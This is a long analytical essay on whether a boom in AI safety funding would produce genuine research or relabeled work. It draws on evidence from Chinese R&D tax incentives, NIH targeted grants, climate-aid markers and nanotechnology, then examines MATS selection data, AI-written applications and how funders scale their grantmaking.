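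For a new training method, results from one model before and after the change are more useful than a correlation across many models. Suppose an applicant's pilot reduces successful jailbreaks from 40% to 10% while the model's general test scores stay the same. That is good evidence of a specific gain in safety, unless the model has started refusing everything. The funder should therefore also ask how often it refuses harmless requests. If the general scores rise as well, the method may still be valuable, but the funder would also be paying for capabilities research.

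Some safety research has no suitable benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out work on making models transparent and on finding hidden backdoors because neither area had well-established benchmarks. Theoretical work has even less to measure. A funder that required benchmark scores to have a low correlation with general capabilities would reject these projects without learning anything about them. Applicants would also learn to pick benchmarks with low correlations, which is no harder than describing their work in safety terms.

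The hypothetical team that wants models to follow written instructions more exactly could choose between two existing kinds of test. Scores on IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as word limits, had a 57.8% correlation with capability. The correlation was 16.1% for a set of scenarios in which users try to trick the model into breaking a rule. A grantmaker could reasonably ask the team to use the harder scenarios, but no benchmark score can settle the two reviewers' disagreement about what companies would do with a better product.

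## Does earmarked money change research or only its name? Evidence from other fields

Governments have often attached money or credit to a label, and in some cases researchers have measured the effect on the work itself. This section covers a Chinese tax cut for corporate research, targeted medical grants in the United States, foreign aid counted as climate spending, and the nanotechnology programmes of the 2000s. For each case, it asks how easy it was to relabel old work, whether anyone could check what the work contained, and whether genuine work also grew.

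### Chinese firms and the research tax cut

China's InnoCom programme cut a firm's income tax rate to 15% if its research and development (R&D) spending was a large enough share of its sales. After a reform in 2008, the standard rate was 25%, and the required share was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. The lower rate applied to all of a firm's profit, so a firm just below the required share could gain a lot from a small increase in that share.

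A hypothetical firm has sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and R&D spending of 7.5 million, or 2.5% of sales. It needs 9 million in R&D spending to qualify. If its accountant reclassifies 1.5 million of travel and office costs as R&D, its tax bill falls from 7.5 million to 4.5 million without any change in its research.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Unusually many firms reported R&D right at the share required for the tax cut, and each size group clustered only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low rates before 2008, showed no clear cluster until the reform ended those rates. To estimate the programme's effect, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the distribution it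 should not have affected, and compared that curve with the actual distribution. They estimated that in 2011, among firms close enough to a threshold to respond, the programme raised reported R&D by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones.

Chinese accounting rules let researchers look for relabeling within that increase. The rules count R&D as part of administrative expenses, which also include office salaries, business travel and equipment. If a firm relabels some of these other expenses as R&D, they fall by the amount it moved, whereas doing more research need not change them. These other expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they had to report. The drop disappeared when Chen and colleagues tested a size group against another group's threshold, and they found no sign that firms misstated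 their sales instead.

Firms that join the programme differ from those that don't, so the drop doesn't directly measure relabeling. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the costs of real research and certification and the risk of punishment for relabeling. The expected cost of relabeling per yuan of reported R&D is (*e*^(ηδ) − 1)/η, where δ is the fraction relabeled. They chose η and four other parameters so that simulated firms matched the real pattern among large firms, which do more than 80% of the R&D. In the full model η was about 6.8. At that value, relabeling one more yuan costs a firm that has already relabeled 40% of its reported R&D seven to eight times as much as a firm that has relabeled 10%.

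In the model, relabeling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D on average, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Real R&D also grew, by 16.4% at the median participating firm.

Relabeling made up a much larger share of the increase in reported R&D than of the total. A large firm that reported 3% of sales and relabeled the average share really spent about 2.27%. If the programme raised its real spending by 16.4%, it would have spent about 1.95% without the programme. Its reported R&D therefore rose by 1.05 percentage points, of which only 0.32 was new research. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, but it suggests that about 70% of the increase was relabeling, even though three quarters of all reported R&D was real.

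The firms that took part were on average 13.5% more productive than those that could have but didn't, and they had better research opportunities, contrary to what simple adverse selection would predict. But when Chen and colleagues simulated bigger tax cuts, the programme drew in less productive firms. With the threshold at 6%, lowering the special rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share by almost 10 percentage points. Real research also increased. Of the cases here, this simulation is the closest to a forecast for a funding boom, although no one observed a government actually raising the reward.

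Some of the drop in other expenses could have innocent causes, such as firms starting to record their research properly once the record was worth money. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was innocent, their other estimates hardly changed. The programme also had real checks, including a special audit and, after 2008, certification by national bodies instead of local ones. Firms could still relabel expenses because an auditor looking at one firm's office costs has trouble telling which of them served research.

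### The price of moving a scientist

The Chinese tax office asked only whether firms did research, not what they researched. AI safety donors also want researchers to switch topics. The best evidence on how much that costs comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research.

Most NIH applicants choose their own topics, but the agency also issues calls for work on topics it has picked. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. Myers measured how similar the text of each call was to a scientist's earlier work, then looked at how similarity and money affected the decision to apply. The earlier work was already published, so scientists couldn't reword it to fit the call.

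Scientists were reluctant to change direction and responded much more to calls close to their existing work, according to *Nudging science in new directions*, the American Economic Association's summary of the study. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers reported that shifting a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $333,000 a year. In the published abstract, Myers says only that the sum is substantial, so the $1 million is best read as an order of magnitude.

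If changing research direction costs that much and rewriting an introduction takes an afternoon, scientists will mostly respond to earmarked money by rewriting introductions unless someone checks. At the NIH, panels organised by scientific subject, such as bacterial disease, review the applications, as Myers describes in an appendix. Scientists who would have to pretend to specialists that their work fits the topic have good reason not to apply. The calls therefore attracted relevant applicants, but few scientists changed their research much.

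The published paper also found that targeted grants draw applications from more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. The NIH calls, like the Chinese tax cut, seem to have attracted better candidates than average. Both programmes had auditors or reviewers before the money arrived.

The study infers scientists' willingness to change their research mainly from who applied, which limits what it can show about relabeling. A scientist who won a targeted grant and then carried on as before could look the same in such data as one who had changed.

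In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an article for the London School of Economics, Myers (2019) was surprised that virtually no major science agency pays scientists to change the focus of their research. He knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists refocus their laboratories, since funders nearly always expect findings and papers. That gives applicants a reason to relabel their existing work to fit the new funding. AI safety does somewhat better, because programmes such as MATS exist largely to help people enter the field.

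Grant length may matter too. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a national sample of academic researchers how a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen terms would affect their plans. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on researchers without secure jobs. Many newcomers to AI safety have no tenure, so a longer grant alone may not persuade them to take up an unfamiliar problem. These findings come from a survey, though, and people may behave differently with real money.

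### Foreign aid with a climate marker

Rich countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries with climate change. By 2018 they had reached $79 billion, according to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. *Coming Out in the Greenwash* (2020), from the Center for Global Development, reports that about $30 billion of that was aid from one government to another. Most donors track this aid with "Rio markers". An official gives each project a 2 if climate is its principal objective, a 1 if climate is a significant objective, and a 0 if neither. A donor can mark a project as a 1 at no expense and earn credit towards a public promise.

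Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment*, checked the markers against the descriptions of 636,962 aid activities by 21 donor countries from 1995 to 2008. They searched for keywords, read the tens of thousands of results, and discarded most because the keywords appeared in an unrelated context. They then checked 8,854 projects that donors had marked but the search had missed, so that unusual wording would not count against a donor.

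Aid donors had marked 10,414 projects as relevant to climate change. The project descriptions supported that label for 41% of them, clearly contradicted it for 31%, and were too vague to judge for 28%. New Zealand had marked tobacco control, Switzerland had marked earthquake safety, and Belgium had marked a "Love movie festival" and a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

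At least some of the mislabeling came from carelessness rather than from governments inflating their record, since the errors ran in both directions. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 12,238 relevant projects that donors had not marked, nearly four times the number that donors had clearly marked in error. Many of the unmarked projects helped countries adapt to a changing climate, which the marker officially excluded at the time, but 3,254 of them concerned cutting emissions, which the marker was meant to cover.

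Politics explained some of the rest. For each extra percentage point of green party members in a donor's parliament, the share of projects the donor marked was about 0.1 percentage points higher, whatever the projects contained. Donors marked only 1.6% of all projects, so 0.1 points is about a sixteenth of that share. Donors with left-wing governments mislabeled less. The link with green parties was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis, and the models explained at most about 15% of the variation.

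The OECD objected that keywords can't capture every kind of climate project, that officials may know more than the short public descriptions contain, and that the markers were voluntary for most of the period. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) answered some of these objections with a later check, *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*. They read the title and description of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked for adaptation in 2012, when reporting was standard. They found no explicit link to adaptation in 66% of the projects and too little information to judge another 8%. Donors had claimed $10.1 billion, but the projects the check confirmed were worth $2.35 billion.

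Most of the mislabeled projects were related to climate or the environment. In Weikmans and colleagues' second classification, 56% were other kinds of environmental work, 14% aimed to cut emissions, and 28% had no connection with climate or the environment. The researchers took this as a sign that aid agencies were unclear about what adaptation meant. Germanwatch, an environmental group that had checked the 2010 projects, listed four likely causes. Two were about unclear definitions, and the others were hurried coding and political motives.

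Weikmans and colleagues had the resources for only one round of coding, and an official might know of an adaptation component that the description left out. However, the OECD's rules require the project documents to state the objective explicitly. Donors could also count the whole cost of a road or a dam as adaptation even if only one part of it related to climate, which exaggerated the amount of money rather than the number of projects.

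None of this shows whether real climate aid grew. Michaelowa and Michaelowa cited their related work, which found that the political factors that affected the labels had little effect on actual climate aid. In *Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance*, Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022) trained a language model to sort 2.7 million aid projects by their descriptions. The model identified $80 billion of climate projects between 2000 and 2019, and they concluded that actual climate finance may be much lower than estimates based on the markers.

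Better labeling can also make growth look faster than it is. Development Initiatives, a research group that studies aid data, found that donors had become more careful about marking renewable energy projects as relevant to climate change, which exaggerated the upward trend in climate aid. The new marks were correct, but part of the apparent growth came from projects that had always been relevant and had previously gone unmarked. A rising count of AI safety projects could mislead in the same way if, for example, language researchers started applying the label "AI safety" to relevant work they had been doing for years.

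### Nanotechnology as an umbrella term

The label in the climate case went on a form, but in nanotechnology it became the name of a field. The United States began its National Nanotechnology Initiative in the 2001 budget year with a little under $500 million, and annual spending approached $2 billion by 2010. Other countries started their own programmes. The American programme defined nanotechnology as work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can behave unusually.

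A lot of chemistry already happened at the nanometre scale. Chemists had studied suspended gold particles since the 1850s, and industrial catalysts often contain metal particles a few nanometres across. A chemist who had worked on such catalysts for ten years could truthfully call that work nanotechnology. David Berube argued in his 2006 book *Nano-Hype* that much of what people sold as nanotechnology was ordinary materials science under a new name, though this was his judgement as a critic and not based on a count.

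Counts of nanotechnology papers are hard to interpret because they usually depend on words in titles and abstracts. Suppose chemists publish 1,000 papers a year on very small particles, and 100 of them use a word beginning with "nano". After the money arrives, 600 of them do. A search would then find six times as many nanotechnology papers, even if nobody had changed an experiment. A better test would adapt the method Chen and colleagues used on company accounts, and also count papers that describe the same materials in older terms, such as "colloid" or "ultrafine particle". If the number of those papers fell by about as much as the number of "nano" papers rose, most of the growth was probably relabeling. If it held steady, most of the growth was probably new work. There seems to be no estimate for nanotechnology that separates real from relabeled work as cleanly as the Chinese one does.

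The sociologists Arie Rip and Jan-Peter Voß offered a more charitable account in a 2013 article on "umbrella terms". An umbrella term such as "nanotechnology" or "sustainability research" connects work that scientists are already doing to promises that politicians and the public care about. It starts as a loose proposal that few people need to take seriously. As agencies fund programmes under the name and universities set up matching centres and journals, the term begins to influence what people work on.

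On this view, relabeling can come first and real change later. Suppose the catalyst chemist adopts the word to get a grant, which gives her access to a shared microscope and an office next to a biologist. Five years later, the two are working on something neither would have tried alone. A study that looked only at the first year would record pure relabeling. The same process could also give a field new buildings without changing its experiments. Rip and Voß described how such terms work but did not estimate how often a new name leads to new research.

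### AI safety on the same three questions

The answers differ a good deal from case to case.

| Case | Was relabeling cheap? | Could anyone check the content? | Did real work grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese R&D tax cut | In small amounts | Partly, through audits | Yes, by 16% at the median participating firm |
| NIH targeted calls | Probably not | Yes, specialist panels did | Some scientists moved a little, at a high price |
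| Climate aid | Almost free | Yes, but outsiders rarely did | Unclear, and probably less than the labels suggest |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | Reviewers could judge quality, but not easily novelty | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| AI safety | In an application, yes | Partly, with few evaluators | Probably, by an unknown amount |

Relabeling an AI safety application takes about as little effort as marking an aid project. The hypothetical professor who shrinks neural networks for phones did it in two paragraphs. But the Chinese estimates suggest that relabeling gets steeply harder as the pretence grows, and something similar should hold for grants. The chatbot founder has to deliver a benchmark that somebody might run, while the professor has much less to fear because she promised research she really does. If the pattern carries over, modest relabeling by competent people should be far more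 common than fraud.

AI safety funders' checks on what they fund fall somewhere between those of the NIH and those of climate donors. AI safety grantmakers read full proposals and many know the science, which is better than an official scoring a project from a few lines of text. But there are few of them, and they have less to check against because specialists disagree about the definition of AI safety. Climate donors had a written definition of adaptation and still applied it wrongly to about two thirds of their projects. Many doubtful AI safety projects will therefore probably be related work that people sincerely labeled as safety, like the environmental projects that donors marked as adaptation.

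The comparison with AI safety is weak in several ways. A Chinese firm that met the requirements was entitled to its tax cut, whereas a grantmaker can turn down anyone for any reason, which should keep relabeling lower in AI safety. But relabeling could also be harder to detect there, because an auditor only had to find out whether money had paid for research, while a grantmaker has to judge whether research will reduce a danger that may be years away.

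The amount of money needed to get researchers to change topics probably differs between fields as well. A biologist may need new equipment, new laboratory animals and years to learn the techniques. A machine learning researcher can often start on a safety question with the same computers and much of the same code. If donors gave AI safety 1% of the pledges, it would receive $2.5 billion a year. At the NIH price, that would pay for about 2,500 researchers to change direction slightly. If switching is cheaper in AI, the same money would produce more real change, and applicants would have less reason to fake a change.

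Climate aid also differs because the governments that marked the projects were paying for them. That makes them more like an AI company that calls its product development safety research, or a donor who describes her own giving as AI safety, than like a grant applicant. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to how many grant applications are relabeled, but they are better evidence of what happens when nobody outside an organisation checks how it describes its own work.

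Nobody seems to have published a direct study of how AI researchers change their topics or wording in response to safety funding. The nearest evidence is testimony. For example, Saphra and Wiegreffe describe language researchers moving into mechanistic interpretability, but do not count how many of those researchers changed their experiments.

A study like that looks feasible. AI researchers put most of their papers online, often within weeks of finishing them, so anyone could compare a researcher's work before and after a grant. Relabeling would show up as a change in the introductions while the methods, datasets and tests stayed the same. Because the whole field's vocabulary is shifting, the study would need to compare grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, and only funders know who those applicants are.

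## Does selection hold up as applications and funders multiply?

Kidd wants broad outreach followed by strict selection. Whether that works depends on both who applies and how good the reviewers are, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a funder's reviewers approve 80% of genuine proposals and 20% of nominal ones. In an ordinary year they receive 100 genuine proposals and 20 nominal ones. They approve 80 genuine and 4 nominal proposals, so 95% of the grants go to genuine work. Then a boom brings in 150 genuine proposals and 1,000 nominal ones. With the same error rates, the reviewers approve 120 genuine and 200 nominal proposals, and only 37.5% of the grants go to genuine work. To get back to 95% while still approving the 120 genuine proposals, they could approve only about 6 of the 1,000 nominal ones, or 0.6% instead of 20%.

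Approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is genuine by 80/20, or 4. In the ordinary year, the odds start at 5 to 1 and rise to 20 to 1. In the boom, they start at 0.15 to 1 and rise to only 0.6 to 1. Raising the odds from 0.15 to 1 up to 20 to 1 would take a multiplier of about 133.

Raising the pass mark until 95% of grants were genuine again would exclude many genuine proposals. Suppose reviewers score each proposal, and the scores of genuine and nominal proposals follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to produce the 80% and 20% approval rates. With the higher pass mark, reviewers would approve about six of the 150 genuine proposals. Four separate rounds of review would do better, leaving 61 genuine projects and about two nominal ones, but that is still fewer genuine projects than in the ordinary year. It also assumes that each round catches different mistakes,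 whereas a well-written pretence that fools one reviewer will probably fool the next.

The acceptance rate in this example falls from 70% to 28% as the grants get worse. A funder that rejects a growing share of applicants may therefore look stricter without having changed its standards.

### The MATS record

MATS has published more about its selection than most organisations in the field. Kidd gave its acceptance rates for 2022 and 2025 in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. The 2026 rate comes from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned working analysis of its own data. The cohort sizes come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

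| Programme | Fellows | Mentors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 5.7% |

The 2025 rate counts everyone who completed the first stage of the application. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. The 2026 rate is based on 126 offers to 2,203 applicants. Dividing fellows by acceptance rates suggests roughly 94 applicants in 2022 and 2,300 in 2025, so applications grew about 24-fold in three years and then stopped growing. MATS has also become more selective about mentors. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

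Habryka had said it was "very very obvious" that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and Kidd cited the falling acceptance rate as part of his reply. Habryka answered that his argument already assumed a falling rate, because the rate would fall if more people were trying to get in for the wrong reasons. He said that only a rising rate would have counted against him. He is right on this point, for the reason given in the invented example.

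Kidd also said that measures of participants' technical ability had risen consistently, citing mentors' ratings, the jobs people went on to, and scores on CodeSignal, a standardised programming test. Habryka suspected that MATS had taken on more mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skill, and had found them participants with that skill. He also said that half of the participants at the end of a programme "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all".

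Kidd thought the claim about half of the participants was wrong, judging by those he knew, but he called Habryka's account of the ratings basically correct. More mentors now run experiments instead of working on theory, and they want people who can carry out research. Kidd considers this an improvement. He added that MATS had often tried workshops and reading groups on AI strategy, but that few people took much interest.

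Someone who took part in both the fourth and the eighth programmes found fewer very impressive people in the later group, but also fewer very incompetent ones. Some seemed never to have thought about AI as a threat to human survival, though most were very worried about it. Another commenter suggested an innocent explanation for any decline. People who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first programmes, so later ones had to draw on newer recruits. That would lower the average level of understanding even if nobody was pretending.

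### What MATS's own data show

Since that exchange, MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* has compared mentors' ratings from four programmes. Each rating is the average of scores for subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the programme's mission.

| Programme | Ratings | Mean (out of 10) | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
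| Winter 2025 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

These figures don't fit either man's account well. Mentors' ratings had neither risen nor fallen over the three programmes before Kidd wrote. The latest programme did best, but one result isn't enough to establish a trend. MATS called the ratings remarkably stable and pointed out that keeping them level while the programme grew was something of an achievement.

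But stable ratings may hide real changes. The mentors differ from one programme to the next, they choose their own fellows, and a mentor who is used to strong fellows may mark more harshly. The four scores also barely separate the qualities Kidd and Habryka are arguing about. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation, because a mentor who thinks highly of someone's research tends to rate that person highly on everything else. If understanding of AI risk had fallen while technical skill rose, the ratings might not show it.

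CodeSignal scores support Kidd's case even less. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with mentors' later ratings in three programmes. The analysis's overview, MATS (2026), reports that a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, yet the scores had almost no correlation with those ratings. The weak correlation is partly a statistical effect. If nearly everyone admitted did well on the test, the remaining differences between them may be too small to matter. Even so, rising CodeSignal scores are poor evidence that researchers are getting better.

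The rest of the application was also a weak predictor of mentors' ratings. In the same three programmes, everything MATS knew about applicants beforehand explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. The analysis concluded that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy" and that the pool of applicants probably limits quality more than the selection method does. This suggests that a better application form may not make up for a much worse pool.

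MATS selects to some extent for agreement about AI risk. In 2026 applicants ranked a list of AI risks, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divided applicants into fifths by this score. Mentors put 15.1% of the top fifth on their lists of people they wanted, and 3.8% of the bottom fifth. The number of AI safety courses and programmes on an applicant's record predicted almost nothing. People with the expected views do better, but an applicant can learn the expected order without believing it or understanding the reasons for it.

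The factual part of the dispute looks resolvable. Habryka asked for ratings broken down by mentor, which would show whether mentors who taught in several programmes thought their fellows were getting better or worse. MATS could also take written answers about AI risk from old and new applications, remove the names and dates, and have the same people mark them all. Publications could help if MATS counted them at the same interval after each programme. So far, 14% of the winter 2026 group have published, against 62% of the summer 2024 group, but the newer group has had about six months to publish and the older one about two years.

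Kidd suggested following participants from several training programmes over time. His example was SPAR, a remote, part-time programme that takes about three times as many people as MATS and pays no stipend. He would bet that its participants' research has much less impact on average, but acknowledged that other differences between the programmes could explain the gap.

None of these measurements would determine what MATS should select for. If technical skill has risen and understanding of the risk has fallen, Kidd and Habryka could both be right about the facts and still disagree about whether the programme has improved. The people who choose the mentors have great influence. Kidd relies on a committee of experts to choose them and accepts that picking the committee introduces some bias. One critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all its mentors who worked on the hard problems. Kidd replied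 that the accusation referred to two people. The critic then called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, but maintained that deferring to a committee did not excuse funding the wrong research.

### What founders do after selection

By Kidd's count, about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something. Habryka fears that such people will end up selling training environments to AI companies, partly because they may drift after they are selected, which no entrance test can rule out. Kidd counts two such companies against about 150 safety organisations, which suggests that this has been rare so far, but the bet Habryka offered runs to November 2027.

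They also need to agree on which companies to count. One commenter argued that a training environment that teaches models to lie less is worth having. Current models make so many careless errors that deliberate misbehaviour could go unnoticed among them, and reducing the errors would make it easier to spot. Habryka accepted that some environments might help, but he expected most to resemble an exercise in finding things on Wikipedia. He thought sellers would describe such exercises as a way to reduce false statements, when they would mainly make models more capable. A buyer could test that description by checking whether the exercise also raised a model's general scores.

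The organisations on Kidd's side of the count are also open to dispute. He named seven that the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped launch, and said he was particularly excited about the incubator's work. Habryka felt excited about two of the seven, quite negative about one, and neutral or confused about the rest. He proposed that a small panel of people they both trusted judge the results in five years.

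Another commenter explained why founders might drift even after careful selection. A normal start-up learns from its customers whether it is doing something useful. A safety nonprofit mostly gets its feedback from funders, AI companies and its social circle in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the commenter thought the AI companies strongly influenced both the funders and the social circle.

### Applications that AI helps to write

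Language models have made a plausible application much less work to write. Suppose an application for $500,000 takes a week, and the applicant values that week at $2,000. Applying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.4%. If a model cuts the work to an hour worth $50, a chance above 0.01% is enough. A stricter screen would deter far fewer weak applicants, because they would lose almost nothing by trying.

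When choosing fellows for its summer 2026 programme, MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* found that 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%, had submitted at least one answer that Pangram rated as at least 90% AI-generated. By question, the share was about half for the questions on technical governance, a third or more for those on experimental research, and 7% to 12% for writing samples.

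*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a working paper on Pangram and three rival detectors, distinguishes two kinds of error, passing AI text as human and flagging human text as AI. The second kind would have to be very common to explain MATS's result. Pangram checked about 2.4 answers per applicant, so if it wrongly flagged 5% of human answers, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 12% of applicants who had written everything themselves. To reach 37% that way, it would have to wrongly flag more than one in six human answers.

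Mentors wanted 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of the main AI risks Pangram had flagged for AI use, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation it rated as human. MATS couldn't tell whether reviewers were penalising the style or the answers were weaker. A flag also doesn't show whether an applicant's work is AI safety in name only, because the hypothetical chatbot founder might use a model to imitate a safety researcher, while a capable researcher with poor English might use one to explain a real idea.

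MATS also uses AI to screen applications. A language model screened all 2,203 applicants in the first stage, and 90% passed. Models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria, which helped cut the pool from 1,991 to 804 before mentors made their choices. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors hardly ever wanted an applicant the model had marked for rejection, but they wanted only about 3% of those it had marked for consideration. Such screening saves time but does not replace the mentors' judgement.

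The automated scores seem to miss things, though. Applicants whom MATS classed as cheaters scored well on a test of research judgement, but mentors rarely chose them. The overall score also barely correlated with results on a work test that Anthropic designed, but only 87 people took that test, and all had already done well enough to reach it.

The US National Institutes of Health, which receives far more proposals, announced in July 2025 that it would limit each researcher to six applications a year and refuse applications that AI had substantially written. A cap stops one person from sending in 40 proposals, but it doesn't stop 1,000 people from sending in one each, and an AI safety boom might well attract them. If a cap cut the nominal proposals in the invented boom from 1,000 to 500 without excluding any genuine ones, the genuine share of grants would rise from 37.5% to 55%.

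MATS received about as many applications in 2026 as in 2025, so the ease of applying has not yet led to a surge. But MATS offers a few months of demanding full-time work under a mentor, which is much less attractive to someone feigning an interest in safety than a large grant with little supervision.

### Coefficient Giving's growth

The best-known evidence that a funder can grow without lowering its standards comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. Mendel (2025) reported in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025, while its staff tripled over roughly the same period. The team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had "stayed about the same", with as large a share of excellent grants as before.

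Mendel is one of the team's grantmakers and was writing to recruit more. The people who made the grants also judged them, within about a year and before most of the research could have had much effect. His claim is still informative, because a team that had run out of strong applications should have noticed. But it can't show that the grants reduced any risk, and a critic who rejects the team's view of which research matters has no reason to accept its estimate. One such critic commented on the post that most of the organisation's grantmakers lacked a technical understanding of the hard parts of alignment.

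The growth also involved trying to get better proposals, which is how Mendel spends most of his time. For example, he describes projects he wants to fund or urges applicants to be more ambitious. One researcher asked him for $10,000 to run an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and a colleague $1 million to start something larger, and they founded Theorem, which works on proving software correct. A second grantmaker said the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel, because nobody else knew those areas as well. Extra staff can therefore add genuine proposals to the pool, which the invented example doesn't allow for.

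Spending has since risen much further. Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical safety, security and efforts to build the field, so they can't be read as a continuation of Mendel's series. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

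Larger grants explain some of the increase. Most of the grants above $20 million that its catastrophic-risk teams have ever made date from 2026. The largest for AI safety was $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. The three grants total about $298 million. Their recipients are well-known people or organisations, so the grants are little evidence of how well the staff could judge applicants they didn't know.

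Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The organisation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him about an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman was already well known as a winner of the Fields Medal, but with less time per grant, the staff have to rely more on reputation. The announcement includes no new estimate of impact per dollar to compare with the team's 2025 judgement.

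Coefficient Giving has partly dealt with the growing pool of applicants by relying less on open applications. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff now put more effort into deciding what the field lacks and finding someone to start it, and they closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. People can't flood a funder with applications when they have to wait for an invitation. But able people unknown to the staff lose a way to get funding, and anyone the organisation rejects or never considers can still approach other donors.

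### Many funders and one weak project

More funders give a weak project more chances. Suppose ten funders judge it independently, and each has a 10% chance of accepting it by mistake. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the project finds a funder about 65% of the time, even though each funder is as careful as it would have been alone.

This result assumes that the funders decide independently and that one acceptance is enough. If the funders all copied one another, the project's chance would stay at 10%, and if they shared advisers so closely that they made only three separate decisions, it would be 27%. If the project needed money from three of the ten, its chance would fall to 7%. That requirement offers less protection in a boom, because a donor with $20 million to give away can pay for the whole project.

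*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) warns donors that when a fairly well-known project hasn't found money from existing funders, there is sometimes a good reason. A donor who looks for neglected projects may therefore find many that other funders have rejected, and the donor who eventually funds such a project is likely to be the one who has most overestimated it. Linch wrote this while working as a volunteer and contractor for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on the long-run future, including AI safety.

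Rejections by other funders give a donor strong reason to doubt a conventional project from a well-known laboratory, but very little reason to doubt a strange idea from someone with no connections. Suppose a project has an even chance of being genuine, and each funder accepts genuine projects 80% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time. The chance that the project is genuine falls to 18% after one rejection and to about 1% after three. If the genuine version would be so unusual that each funder would accept it only 20% of the time, the chance after three rejections is still 41%.

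The strange idea also gains most from having many funders. It gets money 20% of the time with one funder and 89% of the time with ten. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* lists further advantages of having many funders: people are less afraid to criticise a funder when they can turn to others, different funders know different people, and competition pushes funders to be quicker and better.

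In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more useful. It was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been supporting such work. If the only funder had been a cautious one, those projects would have had to wait.

Some organisations need a second funder even though the first one likes them, and in these cases the second donor isn't correcting or repeating anyone's mistake. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees, for example, don't want most of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

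New donors often can't tell which of these situations they are in. Scott Alexander raised the question in May 2026 under Coefficient Giving's recruitment post. He sometimes serves as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings people in for a month or two to direct millions of dollars, largely to organisations that seem good and short of money. He asked why Coefficient Giving found grantmaking so hard to staff if this approach works, and whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

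The post's author said a good organisation might still need money because it wanted other donors, because it had only recently found a use for more, or because Coefficient Giving hadn't had time to look at it. But the author also had "specific information" that counted against some of the other fund's choices, and wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same ones. A commenter replied that it would be very useful to tell the other fund which organisations fell into which group.

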